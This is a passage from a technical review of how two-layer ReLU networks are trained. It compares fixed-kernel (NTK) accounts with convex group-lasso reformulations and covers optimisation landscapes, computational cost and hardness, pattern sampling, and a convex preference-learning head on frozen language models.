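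Kharel and colleagues, whose error bound depends on the trained kernel, checked how much training simplifies it. On synthetic and benchmark regression data, they found that its effective dimension was much lower after training than at the start. They also report that, in an experiment with 2,048 training points and 51,712 weights, the points occupied far fewer activation regions than the network has weights. This would be true in any case, because 2,048 points cannot occupy more than 2,048 regions.

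*A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews measurements in which the kernel's leading eigenvectors turn towards the target function during training, so the network fits the target faster. This change is hard to predict. The kernel is made up of the network's first derivatives, whose rate of change depends on the second derivatives, and the rate of change of those depends on still higher derivatives.

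### The kernel after training

Some researchers train a network, compute its kernel at the final weights, and use that kernel for regression. This regression often predicts well, as Schwab and colleagues noted about deep networks. Its success does not support the kernel account, and a short calculation for the two-layer ReLU network shows why.

Multiplying all the weights w by a number s multiplies the output by s². Differentiating with respect to s at s = 1 gives

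w·∇f(x) = 2f(x), or f(x) = ∇f(x)·(w/2).

The trained function is therefore linear in its own final gradients, with weight vector w/2, so its squared RKHS norm under the final kernel is at most |w|²/4. At an optimum of the weight-decay objective, ½|w|² equals the group norm S, so this bound is S/2.

A single neuron with |u| = |a| = 1 has a squared norm of at most ½ under its own final kernel, but an infinite norm under the initial NTK when the input has three or more dimensions. So whatever function the network has learned counts as simple under the final kernel, even if that function is wrong. A good fit with this kernel is evidence that the network learned useful features, but not that the features were there from the start, since one has to train the network on the labels to obtain the kernel.

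Even a trained network's kernel falls behind the network if it stays fixed as the data grows. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million examples, extracted each network's final kernel, and used it to fit 500 examples. The kernels kept improving as the networks' training sets grew. They also took the kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of examples and fit it to more and more data. Its error fell more slowly than that of a network trained on all the data. Additional examples therefore keep improving the features, not just the weights on them.

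These results support a learned kernel over a fixed one, which is consistent with the convex account. They do not show that the networks learn the mix of masking kernels that the group lasso selects, because nearly all the networks tested have many layers.

### Where the fixed kernel holds up

Small tabular datasets suit the fixed kernel. In another 2019 paper, Arora and others tested it on a large collection of UCI datasets, where it beat the corresponding finite networks and random forests, which are a strong standard method. With few examples, choosing features from the labels risks fitting noise, a risk that a fixed kernel avoids. This may also be why learned weights gave only a modest and uncertain advantage in the earlier UCI comparison with the group lasso.

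Fine-tuning can also behave like training with a fixed kernel. In 2023, Malladi and others fine-tuned a pre-trained language model on 14 tasks and found that training often behaved like kernel regression when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. Pre-training had already supplied useful features, so the weights did not have to move far. The kernel is computed at the pre-trained weights. It stays fixed during fine-tuning, but it is a product of feature learning on a much larger dataset.

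Mallak and colleagues found a case where the infinite-width kernel at a random start beats the network on the usual score. They cut a round hole out of the flower photograph and filled it in with each method. The kernel scored 20.2 decibels on the whole image and the network 17.1, so the kernel's mean squared error was about half as large. Inside the hole, the kernel scored 12.1 and the network 9.0. Mallak and colleagues still preferred the network's picture, which continued the pattern of flowers into the hole, while the kernel left a blur with rough edges. A blur has a lower squared error than a sharp texture in slightly the wrong place.

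The approximation is also accurate for the very wide networks and large output scales described earlier.

### Infinite width does not rule out feature learning

Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, argued that infinite Bayesian networks cannot learn representations because their kernel is fixed. Chizat and colleagues showed that the scaling of the output matters as well as the width, so this argument and the experiments above do not establish that infinite width is the wrong limit for studying neural networks.

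Extending the earlier four-weight example to m neurons shows the difference. Half of the neurons add to the output and half subtract from it, all weights start at 1, and the network has to output 1 at x = 1. If we scale the sum over neurons by α, gradient flow multiplies the kernel by √(1 + 1/(αm)²).

| Width | Kernel increase with α = 1/√m | Kernel increase with α = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
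| 100 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 41% |

When α = 1/m, the helpful neurons' weights grow by 55% and the others' shrink by 36%, however wide the network is. The kernel can only change in size when there is a single example, but with several, movements this large can also turn the neurons towards useful directions, which changes which inputs are similar under the kernel.

Under this mean-field scaling, we have to track how training changes the whole distribution of neurons. Huang and Deng review the equations for this, which are much harder to solve than kernel regression. Whether such training reaches the best network is a separate question.

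The maximal update scaling extends the idea to deep networks. It sets the size of the starting weights and the learning rate separately for each layer, so that the features in every layer change as much as they can without the outputs growing unboundedly as the width increases. For a two-layer network, it agrees with the mean-field scaling.

Vyas and colleagues deliberately used the NTK scaling rather than these alternatives, so that every network would approach its kernel as it got wider. Their finding that very wide networks get worse therefore applies to that scaling, not to width in general. It is still relevant to practice because, as they note, the standard initialisation also leads to a kernel at infinite width. In their view, practical networks usually learn features because their width is finite, not because their starting weights are small.

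Whether the kernel stays fixed also depends on the amount of data. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain that the fixed-kernel limits arise when the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays limited. If both grow in proportion, the network's kernel adapts to the labels even in the limit. This fits the observation that practical networks are trained on many more examples than they have neurons per layer.

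Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, classified all such limits for a simpler model, which writes a large table of numbers as a sum of products of vectors. Depending on how the number of terms and the size of the starting weights grow with the table, the model can be in the kernel regime, a mean-field regime, or a regime where the starting weights are so large that it spends most of its training unlearning its initial output. If the vectors in each product must be equal, the model has no kernel limit.

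## Whether gradient descent reaches the optimum of the convex program

The convex program describes the best network for the weight-decay objective, but practitioners run gradient descent, which can converge to a worse network. This can happen even with one neuron and one example (x = 1, y = 1). For β = 0.1, the best weights are u = a = √0.9, which give an objective of 0.095. If u starts below zero, the neuron is off and the squared error has zero gradient, so weight decay shrinks both weights to zero, where the objective is 0.5. The same happens if u starts positive but a starts negative and larger in magnitude, because the neuron switches off before a can turn positive. From standard normal starting weights, gradient flow misses the optimum with probability 5/8.

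### Stationary points solve smaller convex programs

Gradient flow stops at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020) proved in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that each stationary point is the global optimum of a convex program restricted to the activation patterns the network uses.

The proof is short if no example lies exactly on the boundary where a neuron switches. Let e = y − f(X) be the errors, and take a non-zero neuron with weights (u, a) and pattern D. Setting both of its gradients to zero gives

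βu = a XᵀDe and βa = e·DXu.

If we take the inner product of the first equation with u and multiply the second by a, we find that ‖u‖ = |a|. The first equation then gives ‖XᵀDe‖ = β, and u points in the same direction as XᵀDe or in the opposite direction. These are the group lasso's optimality conditions for a non-zero group. In a convex problem they guarantee a global optimum, so no network limited to the same patterns can do better, however many neurons it has.

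A local minimum is therefore a global minimum if the network's patterns include all those in some solution of the full convex program.

The three points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), with labels 2, 3 and −1 and β = 0.1, again provide an example. A network that computes 0.992 max(x₂, 0), with all its other neurons at zero, is stationary. Its objective is 0.600, compared with 0.231 at the optimum, because no neuron fits the label at (1, 0). The network violates the dual condition, which requires that no neuron of length 1 have a correlation with the errors larger than 0.1 in size. The neuron along (0.9, −0.1) has a correlation of −0.91. Wang and colleagues give a test for global optimality whose running time is polynomial in the number of examples and neurons.

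If an example lies exactly on a neuron's boundary, the gradient jumps there. Wang and colleagues call such a point stationary if some average of the nearby gradients is zero, and they use finer patterns that mark these examples as "exactly zero". Ergen and Pilanci extend the theorem to ordinary on/off patterns, but their extension fails for some of these stationary points. One counterexample has inputs (1, −1) and (0, 1) with labels 1.1 and 0.2, β = 0.1, and one neuron with u = (1, 0) and a = 1. The gradients on the two sides of the boundary average to zero, but moving u up or down lowers the objective, so the network is not optimal for either pattern. Such a point is never a local minimum, and even a tiny disturbance moves gradient descent away from it. The extension does hold for local minima.

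Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, bound how much the missing patterns can raise the objective. They assume normally distributed inputs, a number of examples n proportional to the dimension d, and a wide network. They also assume that training changes fewer than half of the initial patterns, selected at random. Then, with high probability, the objective at any stationary point that training reaches is at most C√(log 2n) times the minimum, for some constant C.

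For n = 1,000 the square root is 2.8, so even with C = 1 the bound allows an objective almost three times the minimum. The required widths are also large. With n = d = 1,000 and a failure probability of 1%, Kim and Pilanci's related theorem on randomly sampled patterns requires about 14,700 neurons. They checked on random data and handwritten digits that few enough patterns change. The assumption of random selection is harder to justify, because the labels influence which neurons turn.

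### Downhill paths and connected solutions

Extra width removes one kind of obstacle. Wang and colleagues prove that in a wide enough network, a continuous path leads from any weights to a global minimum without the objective ever rising. A width of n + m* is enough for the following construction, where m* is again the critical width:

1. Balance the two layers of each neuron. Then rescale the neurons' contributions, keeping the training outputs fixed and never raising the penalty, until at most n neurons are non-zero.
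2. Build an optimal network from m* of the free neurons. Let its contribution grow from 0 to 1 while the contribution of the old neurons shrinks from 1 to 0.

In the second step, the outputs and the penalty both change linearly along the path, so the objective is a convex function of position on the path. The objective is lowest at the end of the path, so it never rises on the way.

Gradient descent does not have to follow such a path. In the one-neuron example, a downhill path runs from every dead neuron through zero to the optimum. Gradient flow follows this path only to zero, where it stops because the slope vanishes.

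Width also affects whether paths of optimal networks join the different functions that optimal networks compute. Suppose the three inputs are at 120° on the unit circle, all with label 1, and β is below 1. Optimal networks with two neurons can compute three different functions, one for each input they can single out. Three neurons allow two more functions, one computed with a neuron pointing at each input and the other with a neuron pointing away from each. No path of optimal three-neuron networks joins any two of these five functions, but with four neurons such paths join them all. For example, a neuron pointing away from the first input can grow while the neurons pointing at the other two shrink to zero.

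Eshima and Yamada found that with one-dimensional inputs and no biases, the optimal networks form one connected set at every width from 3 up, with or without weight decay. Weight decay reduces the dimension of this set from 2m − 2 to m − 2 in wide networks, because it forces |uⱼ| = |aⱼ| for every neuron. Eshima and Yamada cite a 2025 theorem by Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci that the optimal networks can be arranged in more ways when the inputs have more dimensions. The circle example illustrates this, because its optimal set is disconnected at width 3.

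### When the best network is zero

The optimum may be useless if weight decay is too strong for the network's width. Eshima and Yamada divide the output of a network of width m by m^p and set the weight decay β to m^(−q). They prove that if q is less than p, the only global minimum for a sufficiently wide network has all weights equal to zero. Because the output is divided by m^p, the weights must be larger to make the same contribution, which multiplies the effective penalty by m^p. The effective penalty therefore grows as m^(p−q), until no neuron reduces the error enough to offset its penalty.

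The NTK scaling with a fixed β is such a case, since it divides the output by √m. For the three points and β = 0.1, the zero network is the only optimum when the network has more than 31,300 neurons.

Eshima and Yamada tested this on a small dataset of yacht measurements and on handwritten digits, with up to 2,048 neurons. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from part of the data, and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. When the theorem's condition held, SGD shrank the weights to zero and AdamW did not. (Their text prints the condition on the exponents the wrong way round, but the condition it gives on β is right.)

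AdamW does not strictly minimise the weight-decay objective, so its result does not conflict with the theorem. But on the yacht data, ordinary Adam also did not go to zero when the penalty was part of the loss. It was therefore far from the global minimum of that objective, and the reason remains open. The convex program may be of little use for understanding networks trained with these widely used methods.

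### Infinitely many neurons

Width can help gradient descent itself. Consider a neuron that is still very small and has balanced layers. Let c be the correlation between the errors and the neuron's output per unit of length, positive if the neuron would reduce the error. Under gradient flow, the neuron's size changes at the rate (c − β) times its current size, so it grows exactly when it violates the dual constraint. A finite network can get stuck because it has no neuron pointing in a violating direction, but an infinite network can have neurons in every direction.

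Chizat and Bach turned this idea into a convergence theorem in 2018. It applies to the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over neurons, and its main conditions are:

- infinite width and infinitely small steps;
- a neuron output that grows in a fixed proportion when all the neuron's weights are scaled up, as it does for ReLU;
- a starting distribution that covers every direction of the weights; and
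- convergence of the distribution of neurons to some limit.

Under these conditions the limit is a global minimum. For ReLU, they need further technical assumptions because of its kink.

The objective is convex in the distribution of neurons, but this is not enough to prove the theorem, because gradient flow can only move neurons continuously and change their size. It cannot add new ones where they are needed, so the starting distribution has to cover every direction. The fourth condition is an assumption about training, which the theorem does not prove. Zeger and Pilanci note that the rate of convergence and the width a finite network needs are still open questions. In this scaling, the coefficient β must also shrink as 1/m to keep the effective penalty constant.

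### SGD compared with the convex program

Pilanci and Ergen first compared SGD with the convex program on the five one-dimensional points from the spline examples. They penalised the biases, set β to 0.001, and trained networks of 8, 15 and 50 neurons from ten random starts each. With 8 neurons, SGD often stopped above the optimum. More runs reached it with 15 neurons, and more still with 50.

The optimum for five examples needs at most five neurons, so all three networks were wide enough to represent it. SGD therefore caused the failures at width 8. The improvement with width agrees with the theory, since a wider network starts with more patterns. In two dimensions, with 50 examples and 50 neurons, most runs ended slightly above the optimum. With a negative example placed close to the positive ones, every run got stuck.

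They also trained a network of 12 neurons on 106 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, with 100 input features per image. The full convex program would have had far too many patterns, so they solved three restricted versions.

| Method | Training objective | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0042 | 62.75% |
| Convex, patterns from the trained network plus random ones | 0.0022 | 66.80% |
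| Convex, patterns from the initial network | 0.0032 | 60.15% |
| Convex, initial patterns plus altered copies | 0.0032 | 60.20% |

The first convex version had the lowest objective and the highest accuracy, but it relied on SGD for some of its patterns. If SGD had reached a stationary point, those patterns could not have lowered the objective further, so the gain would have come from the random patterns. The other two versions had a lower objective than gradient descent but were less accurate, so better optimisation did not reliably improve predictions. With 106 examples, the critical width may be well above 12, in which case part of the gap in the objective may be due to the small network rather than a failure of SGD.

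The other comparisons use more data. Ergen and Pilanci predicted the next value of a heart recording (ECG) from the previous three, with 2,393 examples, 50 neurons and β = 0.005. They ran SGD in batches of 100 and chose its learning rate from a grid using validation data. SGD did not reach the convex program's objective value, and its test predictions were worse. The full convex program is practical here because three input dimensions allow relatively few patterns. The test covers a single recording, though, and does not include Adam.

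Zeger and Pilanci forecast trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange from volume, returns and volatility over the previous five time steps. Using 4,276 training and 1,770 validation samples, they compared the convex program against networks trained with Adam and with SGD with momentum, over a range of penalty strengths and five random starts. The convex program had the lowest validation error overall, and its results did not vary between runs. They do not state the network's width or how they tuned the learning rates, so it is unclear how much of the gap better tuning would close.

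On 90 small UCI datasets, the gap in test performance narrowed as Ergen and Pilanci raised the width from 10 to 50 and then 200. This comparison is the most useful for practice because it covers many problems and suggests that moderately wide networks lose little by using SGD. In a larger UCI comparison, Mishkin and colleagues ran the non-convex methods 21 times on each problem, using three random starts and seven step sizes, and kept the best run. Zeger and Pilanci report that convex training still reached better training objectives.

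Ergen and Pilanci also trained on full image datasets with randomly sampled patterns. The convex model reached 56.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 54.2% and 20.0% for the ordinary network. These results don't compare two ways to train the same network, because the convex model has separate vectors for each class, which for CIFAR-10 means about 250 million weights against 13 million. The convex model also replaces the cone constraints with a mild penalty, and they trained it with the same kinds of gradient methods as the ordinary network.

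Pilanci is an author of all these comparisons. They establish that SGD can miss the optimum, especially in narrow networks, but they are too small and involve too little tuning to show how often this matters in practice.

### Training without weight decay

Without weight decay, every interpolating network is a global minimum, and the starting weights help determine which one gradient descent finds. Large starting weights lead to the kernel solution, as in lazy training, while small ones can lead towards the l1-type solution that weight decay would select.

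Woodworth and others described the whole transition in 2020 for an extension of the earlier model with squared weights,

f(x) = Σᵢ (pᵢ² − qᵢ²) xᵢ,

in which all the weights start at the same value α. The function is linear in x with coefficients cᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and it starts at zero. Under gradient flow on the squared error, pᵢ = αe^(2hᵢ) and qᵢ = αe^(−2hᵢ), where hᵢ adds up the errors over time and examples, each multiplied by the example's i-th input. Therefore

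cᵢ = 2α² sinh(4hᵢ).

Because the vector h is a combination of the training inputs, the final coefficients are the interpolant that minimises

Σᵢ ∫₀^cᵢ arcsinh(s/(2α²)) ds.

For coefficients much smaller than α², this penalty grows as cᵢ², like the squared l2 norm. For coefficients much larger than α², it grows almost in proportion to |cᵢ|, like the l1 norm.

We can apply this to the earlier input (2, 1) with label 2, for which the l2 solution is (0.8, 0.4) and the l1 solution is (1, 0).

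| Starting value α | a | b | Output at the new input (1, 3) | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | less than 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.98 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.24 | 39-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 4,000-fold |

The starting value sometimes has to be extremely small for gradient descent to reach the l1 solution. If the input is (2, 1.9) instead, the l1 solution is still (1, 0), but the two features are almost equally useful. Bringing b down to 0.01 then requires an α of about 10⁻²⁰. At realistic starting values, gradient descent would use both features.

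Similarly, in a ReLU network without weight decay, a small neuron grows exponentially at a rate equal to its correlation with the errors. For the three points with labels 2, 3 and −1, a neuron in the best direction initially grows at a rate of 17.7, while the neuron that the optimum uses for (1, 0) grows at a rate of 0.7. By the time the faster neuron has grown a thousandfold, the slower one has grown by about a third. Training therefore builds up a few directions one after another, much like the algorithm of Bengio and colleagues that adds one neuron at a time.

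Fitting the data in stages does not guarantee the least group norm. For squared error, Boursier and others proved in 2022 that gradient flow from small weights finds the minimum-norm solution when the training inputs are orthogonal, which real data rarely are. For the logistic loss, Chizat and Bach showed in 2020 that an infinitely wide mean-field network approaches the classifier with the largest margin for its l1-type norm, if training converges. The starting weights don't have to be small here, because the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, so their starting size stops mattering.

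### Penalties outside the kernel regime

In the kernel regime, a vanishingly small penalty ‖w − w₀‖² on the distance from the initial weights gives the same weights as gradient flow without a penalty. This is a reason to use that penalty to allow for noise without otherwise changing what gradient flow would learn.

Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* that the agreement breaks down once features change. In the kernel regime, the penalty never pulls the weights along the set of weights that give the same training outputs. When features change, gradient flow follows a curved path, while the penalty pulls straight back towards the start. Part of that pull moves the weights within the set. The training error does not oppose this movement, so even a vanishingly weak pull has an effect if training continues for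 long enough.

The model of Woodworth and others shows how large the effect can be. At α = 10, gradient flow and a vanishing penalty on the distance from the starting weights both predict 2.00 at (1, 3). At α = 0.1, gradient flow predicts 1.24 and the penalty predicts 1.07. Standard weight decay of vanishing strength predicts 1 for every α, because its optimum is the l1 solution whatever the starting weights.

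Whittle and colleagues instead propose penalising the squared length of the path the weights travel during training. They show that under exact gradient flow this is equivalent to early stopping. Their theorems assume smooth activation functions, so they do not directly cover ReLU networks.

They aim to preserve the solution that gradient flow reaches, which makes most sense when the starting weights carry useful information, as in fine-tuning a pre-trained network. In the convex account, the target is the weight-decay optimum, and there is little reason to keep a network close to its starting weights when those are random.

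## What it costs to solve each, and how far each extends to deep networks

Kernel regression and the convex program have no bad local minima, but either can still be too large to solve. The computation needed for kernel regression depends mainly on the number of examples n, while the computation for the convex program depends on the number of activation patterns, which grows rapidly with the rank of the data.

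### One linear system for the kernel

Kernel regression requires computing the n × n kernel matrix and solving one linear system. A direct solver performs about n³/3 multiplications and stores n² numbers. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix takes 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes per number, and a modern graphics processor (GPU) can solve the system in minutes. With five million images, the matrix would take 200 terabytes and the solver would need a million times as many operations. The solver uses the labels only at the end, so ten classes take hardly more work than one.

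Computing the matrix can take longer than solving the system. For a fully connected network, each entry depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, and one formula updates these quantities at each layer. For a convolutional network with pooling, the computation has to compare every position in one image with every position in the other. Two images of 32 × 32 pixels have about a million such pairs, so the CIFAR-10 matrix takes about 10¹⁵ updates per layer, some 30 times the number of multiplications in the solver. Without pooling, only matching positions have to be compared, which cuts the number of updates by a factor of 1,024.

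For larger datasets, the conjugate gradient method avoids the n³ operations of a direct solve. Each step multiplies the matrix by a vector, which takes n² operations, and the steps converge to the exact solution. The number of steps depends on how widely the eigenvalues are spread, so users first transform the system to bring them closer together. Adlam and others used this method across many GPUs for their regression on five million examples.

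Two other methods solve an approximate version of the problem. The Nyström method approximates the kernel matrix from its columns for p selected training inputs, and random features replace the kernel with an inner product of p random functions. Both reduce the work to about np² operations but give a slightly different function from the exact kernel. For an NTK, the gradients of a finite network at its random start can serve as the random features.

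### How many activation patterns there are

Let r be the rank of X, the number of independent directions in the training inputs. It is at most d and at most n. Pilanci and Ergen use a classical bound on the number of patterns,

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k),  k = 0, …, r − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The two sides are equal if the inputs are in general position, which means that no r of them are linearly dependent.

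Each training example divides a neuron's possible input weights into those that switch it on and those that switch it off, with a flat boundary through the origin. When r = 2, the boundaries are n lines, which cut the plane into 2n sectors. When r = 3, they are planes. The n-th plane meets the earlier ones in n − 1 lines, which divide it into 2(n − 1) pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. The first plane makes two regions, and summing the new regions from the later planes gives a total of n(n − 1) + 2.

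The table gives the counts for 100 examples in general position, with d = r. The convex program has 2dP variables and 2nP linear constraints.

| Rank r | Patterns P | Variables | Increase in P if n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 9,902 | 59,412 | 4-fold |
| 10 | 3.8 trillion | 77 trillion | 610-fold |

For fixed rank r, P grows polynomially in n, as n^(r−1). If the rank grows too, the exponent rises, and when r = n all 2ⁿ subsets of the examples are possible. Pilanci and Ergen bound the number of operations a standard solver needs by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)^(3r). Doubling n multiplies this bound by 64 at r = 2 and by about a billion at r = 10.

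They suggest that convolutional networks keep the rank small, because a 3 × 3 filter takes in only nine numbers at a time. The benefit is limited because every patch of every image counts as an example. A single greyscale 32 × 32 image has 900 patches, which allow about 2 × 10¹⁹ patterns at rank 9. Their exact result also requires a separate label for each patch, which a typical convolutional network does not.

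Zeger and Pilanci describe an alternative program without cone constraints, an ordinary lasso over candidate neurons that are each orthogonal to d − 1 of the training inputs. With 100 examples and d = 10, there are still 1.9 trillion ways to choose those nine inputs. Under ordinary weight decay, the lasso's solution is only approximately optimal.

### Why NP-hardness does not rule this out

In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) prove that training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs. This seems to conflict with the convex program's polynomial running time at fixed rank, because two-dimensional inputs with an offset have rank 3 and produce only about n² patterns.

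Froese and Hertrich fix the number of neurons below the number of examples and ask whether any network of that width fits the labels exactly. They encode a logic puzzle in the data, in which exactly one of the three variables in every clause must be true. The encoding uses "levees", ridges in the plane that rise from 0 to 1, stay level and fall back to 0. Each levee takes four neurons. They place data points so that a levee can fit them only if it runs in one of a few directions, and each direction represents one choice in the puzzle. An algorithm that decided whether an exact fit exists could therefore solve the puzzle.

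The convex program does not answer this question because it may use as many neurons as there are examples. Froese and Hertrich attribute the compatibility to this large width and to the regularised objective. Zeger and Pilanci emphasise the regularisation more, crediting weight decay with overcoming the hardness. But the extra neurons are necessary. Weight decay alone cannot remove the hardness, because at the same narrow width and a sufficiently small β, the regularised optimum would still show whether an exact fit exists, so finding that optimum must be hard too.

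With enough neurons, a network can be trained efficiently in any dimension, even without weight decay. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a randomised algorithm that fits n examples exactly with n neurons in time polynomial in both n and d. Finding the exact fit with the smallest group norm takes more computation.

Pilanci and Ergen write that no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on the rank unless P = NP. But the result they cite is about networks with two neurons, so it does not settle the question for wide networks. Kim and Pilanci mention a link between convex training and MAX-CUT, which is more direct evidence. MAX-CUT is the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

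### Sampling the patterns

The usual way to avoid including every activation pattern is to draw random vectors u, record which examples activate a ReLU with weights u, and solve the convex program with only those patterns. Every solution still converts into a ReLU network with the same objective value, but that value is only an upper bound on the true optimum, which the full program would give.

Mishkin and colleagues prove that sampling patterns still gives an optimal network if the sample includes every pattern that some optimal network uses. There are at most n of these, but nobody knows them in advance. A random vector produces each pattern with a probability equal to its weight in the gated network's NTK, so sampling favours patterns with large weights there, regardless of the labels.

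Zeger and Pilanci note that about P log P draws, where P is the number of patterns, are enough to find a global optimum with high probability. This doesn't reduce the work, because it takes more draws than there are patterns. For 100 examples and a data matrix of rank 10, this is more than 100 trillion draws.

Far fewer patterns can give a good approximation. In one experiment by Kim and Pilanci with n = 300 and d = 10, about 30 sampled patterns brought the objective close to the lowest value they found, although there are about 10¹⁷ possible patterns. Their theory also connects the sample size to the kernel. Let H again be the gated network's NTK matrix on the training inputs. The sampled gated program needs about

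8 κ log(n/δ)

patterns, where δ is the allowed failure probability and κ is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of H. When H has no eigenvalue near zero, the average masking kernel over a modest sample of patterns already resembles H, and the sampled blocks can fit any labels without very large weights. For normally distributed inputs, κ is of order n/d, so the sample size is of order (n/d) log n.

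With this many patterns, the gated program's optimum is within a constant factor of its optimum over all patterns. Restoring the cone constraints adds a factor of order √(log n), giving the ReLU guarantee described earlier. The constants are large. For n = d = 1,000 and small β, the two factors in the proof are about 13 and 550, so the sampled optimum could be about 7,000 times the true one. The theorem shows that the error grows slowly with n, but it can't certify any particular solution. It also requires the earlier assumptions about the inputs and a network at least as wide as m*.

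Kim and Pilanci also show that with a penalty on the sum of squares, the optimum falls in proportion to 1/P̃ as the number of sampled patterns P̃ grows, because spreading the weights over twice as many patterns halves the sum of squares. Multiplying the penalty by P̃ removes this effect and leads to regression with the NTK. The group norm doesn't fall when the weights spread out, so it needs no correction.

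### Solving the sampled program

Even with few patterns, the cone constraints are hard to handle because many fast algorithms must find the nearest point in every cone after each step, and each search is itself an optimisation problem. Mishkin and colleagues avoid these searches by solving the gated program first and converting its solution with the cone decomposition described earlier.

Their solver alternates between taking a gradient step on the squared error and shortening every block by a fixed amount, setting any block shorter than that amount to zero. With added momentum, reducing the error in the objective by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many steps, while the guarantee for subgradient descent, the simplest method, would require 10,000 times as many.

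The narrower a cone is, the more the conversion can increase the norm. For example, if a two-dimensional cone is 10° wide, any two vectors in it whose difference is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the cone's centre line have a total length of at least 11.5. In general, Mishkin and colleagues bound the increase by a factor of 1 + 2κ, where κ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value for some subset of the training inputs.

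They describe the conversion as exact without regularisation, and suggest that a smaller β makes the approximation better. A smaller β does reduce the absolute gap between the two objectives, but when the network can interpolate, the objective also shrinks in proportion to β, so the relative gap need not shrink. In the earlier example with two inputs 60° apart and labels (1, −1), the ReLU norm stays 15% above the gated norm however small β becomes. When β is exactly zero, the equivalence covers only how well the networks fit the labels.

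On five small datasets, finding the least-norm decomposition took 38 to 150 seconds. An approximate version was about 100 times faster and gave similar test accuracy, but its neurons don't have to follow the chosen patterns exactly. Mishkin and colleagues also solved the ReLU program directly by adding a penalty for violated constraints and adjusting it until the violations were small.

They compared speeds on 438 problems, made from 73 UCI datasets and six penalty strengths. They used a loose criterion, counting a problem as solved once the objective was at most twice the lowest that any method found. The gated solver reached 50% of problems solved about 100 times sooner than Adam or SGD did on the same gated networks.

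The convex programs were competitive with kernels in accuracy on small data. On 18 datasets with two classes, the sampled ReLU program was more accurate than a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on ten, equal on four and less accurate on four. On CIFAR-10, the gated program reached 56.4%, close to the 58% that Lee and colleagues found for a fully connected kernel. The two figures come from different experiments, so the small gap is weak evidence that the kernel is more accurate.

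Newer solvers use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the variables. The first copy fits the labels, and updating it requires solving a linear system. The second handles the group norm and the constraints, and is updated with simple formulas. After each round, the method adjusts a set of multipliers that pull the copies together. CRONOS, a solver from 2024, runs ADMM on a GPU and solves the linear system approximately. Its error falls as 1/K after K rounds, for any positive value of its main setting. The cone constraints hold only approximately, because the two copies still differ slightly when the solver stops. CRONOS also works with sampled patterns.

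### A convex head on a frozen language model

The convex program is practical on top of a large network if that network is already trained and only a small part needs fitting. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, apply it to preference learning, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to make a language model more helpful. Their method, COALA, freezes the language model and uses its internal features as inputs to a two-layer ReLU network, the head. CRONOS first trains the head to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. COALA then freezes the head's first layer and tunes its output weights with the logistic loss, also a convex problem.

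They compared COALA with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that adjusts the language model's own weights. GPT-4o judged each method's answers against GPT-4's. The table gives the win rates as percentages, corrected for answer length, with COALA first and DPO second. The last column gives COALA's computation on the EduFeedback data as a share of DPO's.

| Model | EduFeedback | IMDb | UltraFeedback | Computation |
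|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 / 24.2 | 24.9 / 24.3 | 20.8 / 17.7 | 17% |
| Dolphin-7B | 40.8 / 34.7 | 39.7 / 33.9 | 31.6 / 26.4 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 / 40.7 | 27.6 / 21.8 | 20.6 / 18.9 | 18% |

COALA is ahead in all nine comparisons, though by less than a percentage point in three. In a blind survey of 107 people, it received 39% of the votes on EduFeedback, compared with 29% for DPO, and 43% on IMDb, compared with 25%. COALA also needed less memory. It ran on a consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes, while the other methods ran on a data-centre GPU with 40.

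Much of the reduction in compute comes from leaving the language model's features untrained, and many kinds of head would take little compute to fit on such features. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that COALA may do worse when those features do not distinguish the preferred answers, as in nuanced creative writing. They also note that the head produces a preference score for a comparison, not a probability distribution over text. They do not explain in the main text how these scores change what the frozen model writes, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the convex head.

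They describe the convex training as globally optimal, although it uses only a sample of the activation patterns. They cite Kim and Pilanci for a proof that the resulting difference is "negligible", but the theorem allows a factor of order √(log n) and assumes normally distributed inputs, which a language model's features are unlikely to be.

### Recovering a sparse network

The number of patterns is much smaller if each neuron uses only a few input coordinates. With 1,000 examples and 100 coordinates, unrestricted neurons can have about 10¹³⁹ patterns. If each neuron uses at most two coordinates, there are 4,950 pairs with at most 2,000 patterns each, which gives fewer than 10 million patterns in total.

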